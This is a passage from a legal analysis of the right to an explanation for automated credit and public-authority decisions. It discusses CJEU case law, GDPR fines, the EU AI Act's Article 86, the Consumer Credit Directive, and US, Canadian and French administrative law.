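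The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency wouldn't have to explain its logic to the applicant. The bank might have to, but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. By treating the score as a decision, the Court put the duty on the agency, which could explain it. This also made the scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

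The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent. Suppose a vendor's agent reads loan files and marks each one "approve" or "refuse", and the lender's staff follow its mark in 97 of 100 cases. The mark probably counts as the decision, even though a human signs the letter. If the vendor decides why and how it processes the data, as SCHUFA did, it would be a controller and would have to give the explanation. If it only follows the lender's instructions, the lender remains the controller and has to find out from the vendor how the agent reached its result.

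A lender that almost always follows a score "draws strongly" on it, but the Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score to meet that test. A lender whose underwriters overrule the agent in a fifth of cases can't tell from the judgment whether it meets the test.

The ruling also means that a lender that applies a rule to a model's score can't treat the score as mere preparation and explain only the rule. In the running example, a rule refuses the loan because the score of 490 is below the cut-off of 620. The rule always follows the score, so it draws on the score at least as strongly as the banks in the SCHUFA case did.

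### What the credit agency had to explain

SCHUFA established who owes the information but not what it must contain. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with that.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It lost in October 2019, having told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the score.

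The judgment was final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. The city considered the agency's information sufficient, although the agency had added nothing since losing in court. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
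- the value that CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but she was refused the contract on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. If the court was right about this, the agency had described a calculation that didn't produce the refusal. Its explanation would then have been false, even though equal weighting is about as simple and deterministic as a scoring method can be and would be easy to explain in a letter.

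The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Its main reason was that people can't properly contest an automated decision, as Article 22(3) allows, without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore found that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The ruling settled the dispute in favour of the broad reading and based the right on a binding article rather than the recital alone.

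The words "actually applied" mean that the reason given must be the one that produced the decision. In CK's case, the Court required the agency to explain how it had arrived at its real assessment and why that differed from the score it had shown her.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the Court held that a controller doesn't meet its duty by merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. The expert's list included more information than most applicants could use. But the Court also held that a controller must explain even a complicated system.

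| What the controller provides | What the CJEU held |
|---|---|
| A complex formula or algorithm on its own | Not enough |
| A detailed description of every step | Not enough |
| Which of the person's data it used | Required |
| How far different data would have changed the result | A national court could find this sufficient for a credit profile |
| The full algorithm | Not necessarily required |

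The suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes would have led to a different decision. For the $10,000 applicant it might read: "With card balances at 30% of your limits, your score would have been 580. With no late payments as well, it would have been 625, and we would have approved the loan." The lender can produce this by rerunning its scoring model with changed inputs. It doesn't need to show the applicant how the model works, and the model needn't be interpretable.

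The Court said the Vienna court "could" accept this, so it is neither compulsory nor always enough. The Court also didn't specify which changes to report, so a lender could choose ones that are true but useless, such as that the applicant would have scored 640 if ten years older. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used "and how", whereas the corresponding passage of the judgment mentions only which data. The release is unofficial and isn't binding, but the added words fit the judgment's requirement to explain the procedure.

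### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see.

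The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) finds it concerning that companies may have to reveal secrets even to an authority. It advises them to prepare a simple explanation of the process and the data, in the hope that nobody will need the technical details. This is sensible, but it works only if the explanation is true. CK's case went as far as it did partly because the explanation didn't match the result.

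*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog commentary written from the consumer's perspective, welcomes the judgment as a first step but notes that people still have no direct right to see how an agency weights their data. An applicant who suspects that an explanation is false may therefore need an authority or a court to check it.

These cases also take a long time. CK's agency first lost in court in 2019, and more than five years later it was still unclear what the agency had to tell her. OQ complained about SCHUFA in 2018, and the CJEU ruled in 2023. A controller may therefore need to keep an old model, or a record of the reasons for its decisions, for years.

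### Fines and court orders

Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the CJEU's ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

Data protection authorities have also fined companies for not explaining automated refusals. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank €300,000. The bank's software had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit rating and a high regular income. When he asked why, the bank sent him general information about scoring but wouldn't say why it considered him a poor risk. The bank was fined even though the software applied criteria and rules that the bank itself had defined. In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company hadn't properly answered them when they asked why.

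In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest fine so far for automated decisions, in a case about Uber's drivers. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform people under Article 13, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law.

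*Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair said that drivers had lost access without warning and that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review at all. Uber has appealed.

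The authority faulted Uber for automating these decisions and for not telling drivers enough. It didn't need to show that the software was hard to understand. A company that suspended drivers without human review whenever their average rating fell below a certain number would face the same objection, even though that rule is very simple.

### What legal experts made of real explanations

The CJEU described what an explanation must achieve but left its form to controllers. State and colleagues had already designed a study of what legal experts think of the explanations that common software tools produce. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and six gave follow-up interviews of about half an hour.

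The experts took the role of in-house legal consultants at a bank. The bank used a random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, to refuse applicants whose risk score was too high. The researchers trained the model on German credit data, and it classified about 82% of cases correctly. Each expert saw one explanation of the whole model and two of three kinds of explanation for a single refusal. They judged these for one applicant whom the model had correctly rated as high risk and for another whom it had wrongly rated as high risk.

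| Explanation | What it showed | What the experts thought |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | A chart of how much each factor matters to the model overall | Unclear, and of little use to someone contesting a refusal |
| Local SHAP | Charts of how much each factor contributed to this result | Divided on clarity; unsuitable for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair |
| DiCE | Two altered versions of the application with a different outcome | Helpful, but with open questions; a small majority thought it suitable for contesting |
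| LORE | An if-then rule for this refusal and another for a different outcome | Divided on clarity; too little about the reasons |

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. Several wanted plain text instead of charts, or both. They also wanted to know why the bank considered a factor relevant, not only that it had counted. One said that the arguments a person would want to make "are not the lines of argumentation that are in most of these". For example, an applicant might want to argue that a late payment was the bank's own mistake, and a chart of factor weights doesn't help with that. The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had been right or wrong about the applicant.

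DiCE shows how different data would have changed the outcome, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. The experts liked that it told customers what they could improve, but considered it inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. If a model penalises people for living in a particular district, the advice to move house may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the bank is allowed to use the address at all. A controller that follows the Court's suggestion may therefore satisfy Article 15 without giving the applicant the best argument against the decision.

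LORE presents its explanation as an if-then rule, but this didn't make it a clear favourite. One expert found it "hardly helpful", while another thought it clearer than the other explanations they had seen. However, only four experts assessed it, and its rules approximate a random forest and are not the rules that made the decision. The study therefore shows only that an if-then sentence isn't automatically clear to a lawyer, let alone to a bank customer.

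State and colleagues acknowledge that nine specialists can't settle what the GDPR requires. The researchers also assumed that the explanations were true to the model, so the study doesn't test faithfulness, which was the problem in CK's case.

### Changes in the UK and the EU

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Rijo reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Companies may now make significant automated decisions about people if they provide safeguards, except where the decision uses special categories of data. The safeguards include giving people information about the decision and letting them contest it. A UK lender therefore no longer needs one of the EU's exceptions to let software refuse a loan. The CJEU's judgments in SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet came after the UK had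 left, so UK courts may consider them but don't have to follow them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would remove lenders' current doubt about the contract exception. The safeguards and the right to meaningful information about the logic would remain.

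The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, on which the rights in Articles 15 and 22 depend. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Until both sides agree on a text, the present Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of it still apply.

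The GDPR's right to an explanation also excludes decisions with meaningful human involvement, because Article 15(1)(h) guarantees the information only for decisions that fall under Article 22. The EU AI Act's separate right to explanation covers some decisions in which a human takes part.

### Would a published rule be enough?

Nothing in Articles 15 and 22 or in the two judgments requires a controller to use human-written rules or make decisions deterministically. Recital 71 tells controllers to use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, and the CJEU repeated this in SCHUFA, which suggests that the GDPR does not prohibit statistical models. The German scoring law at issue in that case allows lenders to use a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that the data are relevant to the prediction. A points table written by hand and never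 tested on data might fail that requirement, although the German court seriously doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR.

Publishing the rules wouldn't necessarily satisfy the duty either. An applicant who received all 3,000 rules of a lender's policy would be no better off than CK would have been with a formula. The Court objected to explanations that are too long or complex to understand, and that objection applies whether a person or a machine wrote them. The Berlin fine supports this, since the bank's software followed its own rules and the customer still didn't learn why it had refused him.

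A lender could probably satisfy the GDPR with a short rule, such as "We refuse applicants whose card balances exceed 80% of their limits, and yours are at 82%." The applicant learns which data the lender used and what would have changed the result. The counterfactual explanation from the learned scoring model also provides this, and the case law doesn't favour either explanation, provided that both are true.

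Rules make it easier to meet the requirement to explain what the controller "actually applied". If a short rule layer decides on the facts, the lender knows what it applied. If a learned scoring model decides, the lender knows the inputs and can test how changing them affects the score. If a language model decides, the lender knows what instructions and documents the model received. Instructions such as "refuse if debts are too high relative to income" show the principles that the lender wanted the model to apply, but the model may have refused the loan for another reason. A lender that can't find out the real reason can't comply. The CFPB said in its withdrawn 2022 circular that such a lender must stop using the model. The CJEU hasn't said this, but the lender would breach Article 15 whenever a refused applicant asked for an explanation.

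A rule layer can also conflict with the GDPR's other safeguards. If software refuses a loan under the contract exception, the applicant can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Suppose a reviewer wants to approve the loan because the applicant's card balances were at 82% only after paying for a funeral. If the rule layer blocks every application above 80% and the reviewer cannot override it, the applicant has had no real human intervention, even if the explanation was accurate.

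## What the EU AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive add

If an underwriter studies the $10,000 application and decides for herself, the GDPR's right to an explanation probably doesn't apply, even if an agent prepared the whole file. Two newer EU laws cover some of these cases. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do, and includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a similar right when a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can repay.

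### Who learns what under the AI Act

Most of the Act's transparency provisions don't require anyone to give the applicant reasons. They distinguish between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer. Many apply only to high-risk systems, which include most systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the financial sector has paid particular attention to point 5(b) of that list, which covers systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score".

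| Who learns something | Provision | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer | Article 13 | How to interpret and use the system's output |
| The human overseer | Article 14 | Enough about the system to interpret, override or stop it |
| The person affected | Article 26 | That a high-risk system makes or helps to make the decision |
| Anyone talking to a chatbot | Article 50 | That they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious |
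| The person who asks for an explanation | Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Under Article 13, a vendor's instructions must describe the system's means of explaining its output "where applicable", which suggests that some high-risk systems may have none. A lender that buys such a system must still give the applicant an explanation under Article 86, so the lender should find out before buying whether the system can provide reasons. Article 14 requires oversight by people, so a rule layer can't replace the human overseer. A lender can satisfy Article 26 without knowing how the system works, using a sentence such as "We use an AI system to help us decide on your application".

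### What Article 86 promises

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the current wording. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right has several limits:

- The system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and critical infrastructure systems don't count.
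- The deployer must have made the decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law may provide exceptions.
- The right applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Unlike the GDPR's right, this one still applies when a human is involved in the decision. If an agent recommends refusing the loan and the underwriter agrees after reading the pay slips herself, the lender has still decided on the basis of the agent's output. But Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a lender could argue that the article doesn't cover a decision in which the underwriter gave the recommendation little weight.

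The system's role is usually easy to describe, even when the system is a language model that nobody can interpret. The lender can tell the applicant that an agent read the bank statements, a scoring model produced the score of 490 and a rule refused the loan. This may be useful, because an applicant who learns that software calculated the $1,300 in monthly debt payments can check the figure and notice that it includes transfers to a roommate.

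The "main elements" are harder to identify because the Act doesn't define them. Recital 171 says that the explanation should help people exercise their rights, and a lender would hardly meet that aim by claiming that the main element was a score below 620. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, takes the broader view in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. On that view, the lender would have to name the card balances and the late payments.

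The Sofia District Court has asked the CJEU how far the duty goes. In *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), it asked whether a mobile phone customer may learn which algorithm calculates her bills, and whether a court may demand the source code. In a dispute between two insurers, it asked whether an expert who used software for a report must fully explain the algorithm, down to elementary calculations. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* comments that a yes would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while a no would let the software licence determine how much anyone can explain. The CJEU took a middle position under the GDPR, where it required a real explanation but not necessarily the algorithm.

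These may be poor test cases. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither could succeed under Article 86 yet. Phone billing doesn't obviously fit any use in Annex III, and a program that merely applies a tariff may not be an AI system.

### When a rule engine is an AI system

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may keep learning after deployment but doesn't have to. Recital 12 excludes systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

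The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain what the European Commission counts as an AI system. They aren't binding, and they warn against applying the definition mechanically.

| Kind of system | Where the guidelines put it |
|---|---|
| A program that follows fixed rules written by people, such as a database filter | Outside |
| An expert system that draws conclusions from encoded rules and facts | Generally inside |
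| Logistic regression | Outside for some purposes, unclear for credit scoring |
| Neural networks and other more complex models that learn from data | Inside |

A program that refuses everyone whose card balances exceed 80% of their limits probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI. But an expert system also runs on rules that people wrote, and the Commission counts it as AI if it combines them through logical inference. This seems to include some of the software that vendors sell as the explainable alternative to learned models, such as engines that produce a proof tree. The Commission's guidelines aren't entirely consistent, since they use early medical expert systems as an example of AI and later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

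Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the February 2025 draft because its examples followed no obvious logic and because it magnified the contradictions in recital 12. The final text is still open to that criticism. The EU legislature also treats some rule-based systems as AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, includes "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies for certification bodies.

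How the lender got its rules may also matter. The Commission excludes basic data processing only if it involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life, including development. If a lender has a language model turn its policy documents into machine-readable rules, as in the prototype for checking loan applications described earlier, the finished program might contain only if-then statements. But people alone wouldn't have defined those rules, so the lender might lose the exclusion.

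Logistic regression raises the opposite problem, because it learns its weights from data but may still fall outside the definition of an AI system. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over this method delayed the draft guidelines. The final guidelines mention logistic regression among established methods of mathematical optimisation, but their examples concern weather simulation and satellite bandwidth. They don't explicitly exclude regressions that score borrowers.

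Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, says it helped persuade the Commission to narrow the definition, though it concedes that the treatment of older statistical models is open to interpretation. It wants logistic regression excluded because the method is "deterministic, interpretable" and doesn't change after deployment. It also calls the method "rule-based", although the weights are fitted to data. Determinism can't distinguish logistic regression from AI either, because a boosted-tree model also gives the same output for the same input.

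The AI Act still applies to a learned model that has a rule layer around it. If a scoring model produces a score of 490 and a fixed rule refuses the loan, the model still evaluates creditworthiness, and the lender still bases its decision on the model's output.

It is less clear whether a system counts as high-risk if a language model only reads the documents and fixed rules do everything else. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment, but never those that profile people. Extracting a salary from a pay slip might qualify, but writing a memo on the applicant's finances looks more like profiling. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help with such questions.

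The Act therefore gives lenders some incentive to use simple rules, since a lender that uses nothing else can avoid the high-risk requirements and Article 86. This incentive comes from the limits of the Act's scope and doesn't imply that rules are the only way to explain a decision. Applicants could even end up with fewer rights, because Article 86 wouldn't cover a refusal based on 3,000 simple rules, even if their combined effect were hard to follow. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive would still provide some protection, as both apply to automated processing whether or not it counts as AI.

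### The Consumer Credit Directive

Directive (EU) 2023/2225 covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. A directive takes effect through national laws, so the exact wording of the duty varies by country. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can demand human intervention if the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This consists of three rights:

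- to get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
- to put their own point of view to the lender
- to ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision

The Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation is much broader than the GDPR's because it applies when a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an underwriter makes the final decision. If an agent calculates the applicant's income and a human does the rest, the applicant can probably still ask for an explanation. The same goes for a spreadsheet or a fixed rule, because the Directive doesn't require the processing to use AI.

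Article 18 also requires the assessment to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate for the loan. An explanation can therefore reveal a breach. If the lender truthfully tells an applicant that their choice of supermarket counted against them, the applicant can argue that the lender shouldn't have used it.

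The Directive doesn't require determinism or human-written rules. A strict rule layer may even make its right to review harder to fulfil. If the reviewer only reruns the same rules on the same facts, the result will be the same, and the applicant may reasonably doubt that anyone reviewed the decision.

### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus on AI, usually called the AI omnibus, postponed much of the AI Act. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, and the presidents of the Council and Parliament signed it on 8 July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later.

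| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26, for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026, under the Directive as adopted in 2023 |

The omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the Act's general starting date. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the starting date for the Article 50 duties did not change either.

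But it is doubtful that a refused borrower can use Article 86 yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. Article 111, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, also exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems put into service before Chapter III applies, unless the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. For credit scoring, that date appears to be 2 December 2027, so the exemption would cover every system in use today unless its design changes in this way.

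On this reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026 but currently covers no credit decisions. A lender could keep using an unchanged scoring model after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under the article. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. The opposing argument is that the legislature listed exactly which sections it was postponing and did not include Article 86. The insurers' case from Sofia raises the related question of whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before it applied.

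For the $10,000 applicant, the Directive matters more for now. If they live in a country that has put Article 18(8) into national law, they can rely on it before the AI Act's high-risk provisions apply.

### Does the lender owe a justification?

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a lender owes the applicant more than a description of what its model did. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that credit scoring is governed by Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

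That article leaves the content of an explanation vague. A lender might read "logic" as requiring only a statement that it used AI, or as requiring every formula in the model. Górski thinks both would be useless to the consumer. Developers designed the usual explanation methods to find faults in their own models, and in earlier studies lawyers struggled to understand the results. A bank that sends a customer a list of weights that the customer can't use may formally comply with the law, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

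The alternative draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but she doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain as she decided the case. She also can't simply say that an expert witness reached the same conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. Its justification would combine the facts of the application with the relevant law and contract terms.

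For the $10,000 applicant, the letter might read: "You earn $3,400 a month and already pay $1,300 of it towards debts. We may lend only if you are likely to repay, and we consider a further loan too risky." This is easy to understand and to dispute. But suppose the score of 490 came from the card balances and late payments, and the debt payments made almost no difference. The letter would then give a good reason for refusing the loan, but not the reason the lender refused it. The applicant might pay off a debt, apply again and get the same score.

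The main danger in separating a decision's justification from how the decision was made is that a lender can choose the most persuasive reason over the true one. Górski doesn't discuss the CJEU's February 2025 ruling, which had already required controllers under the GDPR to explain the procedure they "actually applied".

The Directive's wording also offers limited support for a duty to justify. It requires an explanation of the assessment, including the logic, significance and effects of the processing, but doesn't mention a legal argument for the result. Górski takes "significance" and "effects" to mean that describing the logic isn't enough. That is plausible, but a lender could cover both terms by saying how far the score influenced the refusal. The comparison with judges is imperfect because a judge has to decide according to law, whereas a private lender can generally turn down a customer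 for any lawful reason.

It is also debatable whether other EU law completely displaces Article 86 in credit cases. Article 86 yields only "to the extent" that other EU law provides the right, so it could still apply where that law doesn't. A self-employed builder who borrows for her business isn't a consumer under the Directive, and the Directive doesn't cover mortgage applicants either. Both might need Article 86 if the lender's decision involves a human and therefore falls outside the GDPR's right.

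Górski's claim that a list of weights isn't enough is better supported. The legal experts whom State and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know why the bank considered a factor relevant. But a technical method can still produce something useful. Górski's own examples include methods that tell people what they could do to reverse a decision, such as cancelling their credit cards. A lender could use one of these to find out which factor led to the refusal, then explain in plain language why that factor is relevant to repayment.

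Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications, using the facts of the case and the output of technical explanation methods. Because the model may invent facts, Górski proposes supporting it with a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge about common credit cases and how the scoring system works. These rules would help write the justifications but needn't make the credit decision. They could stop the language model from citing a late payment that never happened. To establish that a real late payment led to the refusal, the lender would still have to test the scoring model.

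## Giving reasons as a public authority

Unlike a private lender, a public authority has only the powers the law gives it, so it must be able to show that each decision falls within them. Its reasons help the person affected decide whether to appeal, and let a court check whether officials applied the right law to the right facts.

Suppose a city pays a housing allowance to tenants who earn less than €1,800 a month, and its officials may waive the limit in cases of hardship. A tenant who earns €1,850 applies and explains that she pays for her mother's care. An AI agent reads her papers, compares her income with the limit and writes a refusal. If she sues, judges will ask whether the stated reasons support the refusal. In some countries they will also ask whether the city was allowed to leave the decision to software.

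### Judging an agency on the grounds it gave

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a US federal agency to briefly state its grounds when it denies a written request. State and local authorities must respect the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials who stop someone's welfare payments must state their reasons and the evidence they relied on, though they needn't write a full legal opinion.

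A court then judges the agency only on those grounds. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles it took from earlier court cases. The Supreme Court found that those cases didn't support the refusal, and it declined to uphold the order on other grounds the Commission might have used. The Commission then reached the same result, this time citing its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

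This limits how an agency can use later analysis of a learned model to defend a decision. If the letter cites the tenant's income, but an expert finds during the lawsuit that the model's output depended mainly on a gap in her employment, the agency can't defend the decision on that basis instead. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court let agencies elaborate on their original reasons later, but held that a new reason requires a new decision.

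*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) added that the reasons must make sense. The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it had come to doubt that the belts would save many lives. It hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency that adopts a scoring model would therefore need evidence that the scores measure what it uses them to measure.

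US courts seldom ask whether an official's stated reason was the real one. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that courts shouldn't probe an official's mental processes, just as they don't probe a judge's. One exception came in 2019, when the Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it.

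Administrative law is laxer here than US credit law, which requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered. An official who reads an agent's draft, agrees with it and signs it has adopted its reasons, and a court would normally inquire no further. It is an open question whether a court would show the same restraint if no official had read the draft. The restraint rests on respect for officials and a presumption that they act honestly, and neither obviously extends to a language model.

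### Formulas that nobody could check

Two US due process cases are often cited against government use of AI, although neither involved a system that most people would now call AI.

The Houston school district scored teachers by comparing their pupils' improvement on tests with a statistical prediction, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. A software company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so the teachers couldn't check them. The district also said it couldn't promptly correct a teacher's score, because the correction could change other teachers' scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He rejected their separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all. He also wrote that a court could strike down the district's policy without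 making the company reveal its secrets. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula that Idaho used to set individual annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many people's budgets fell. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected them, because the state's notices hadn't properly explained the cuts. In 2016 a district court held that the formula itself violated due process. The state had thrown out most of its historical records as unreliable before fitting the formula to the rest, and the results were too inaccurate for setting budgets.

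Idaho's formula was a deterministic, readable regression that could run in a spreadsheet. The courts objected to missing reasons, secrecy and bad data, all of which can also occur with handwritten rules. The Houston case comes closer to supporting a requirement of determinism, because the judge was concerned that teachers couldn't have their scores recalculated. A person affected by a decision from a vendor's language model has the same difficulty if the model can't reproduce it. A stored copy of a learned model would meet that objection just as well as a rule would.

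### Canada and the EU's duty to give reasons

Canada's Supreme Court set out its current approach to reviewing officials' decisions in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). An official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto after it emerged that his parents were Russian spies. The Court found her reading of the law unreasonable. It held that reasons must be internally coherent and justify the decision in light of the facts and the law. It isn't enough that the outcome could have been justified, and judges may not supply missing reasons themselves. The reasons must explain more when the decision has a greater effect on the person.

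Under *Vavilov*, reasons must also address the person's central arguments. A letter stating only that the tenant's income of €1,850 exceeds the €1,800 limit is accurate, but it ignores what she wrote about the cost of her mother's care. Rule-based software that uses only her income will produce that letter every time. A language model can easily write about the care costs, but that doesn't prove they played any part in the decision.

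So far, Canadian courts haven't treated software as a separate problem when a human signs the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a permit applicant argued that immigration software had produced the refusal. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision and reviewed the officer's reasons in the usual way. A government directive on automated decisions requires federal bodies to give people a meaningful explanation. It also requires a person to make the final decision when a system is in the two highest of the directive's four impact levels.

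Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". It applies to the EU's own institutions, but the CJEU regards the duty as a general principle that national authorities must also follow when they apply EU law.

A 2006 case shows that a very simple rule can breach EU law. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a CJEU judge, describes how Spain refused two Algerian men, both married to Spaniards, because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared border database. The alerts didn't include reasons. The CJEU held that Spain should have found out whether the men were a genuine and sufficiently serious threat before refusing them. The rule "refuse anyone with an alert" is deterministic and easy to explain, but applying it left both the men and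 the Spanish authorities without the reason for the alerts.

These duties leave authorities free to choose their technology, but courts in France, Luxembourg and Italy, and the German legislature, have limited the systems that authorities may use.

### France: algorithms that revise their own rules

A French law of 2018 allowed authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Its opponents challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes against the French constitution. They argued that officials would be giving up their duty to assess each person's situation, and that if an algorithm learned new rules on its own, the authority wouldn't know which rules its decisions were based on.

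In decision 2018-765 DC, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law. It reasoned that the law only let authorities assess people according to "rules and criteria defined in advance by the controller". It also listed conditions:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request.
- If the authority can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't base a decision on that algorithm alone.
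- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

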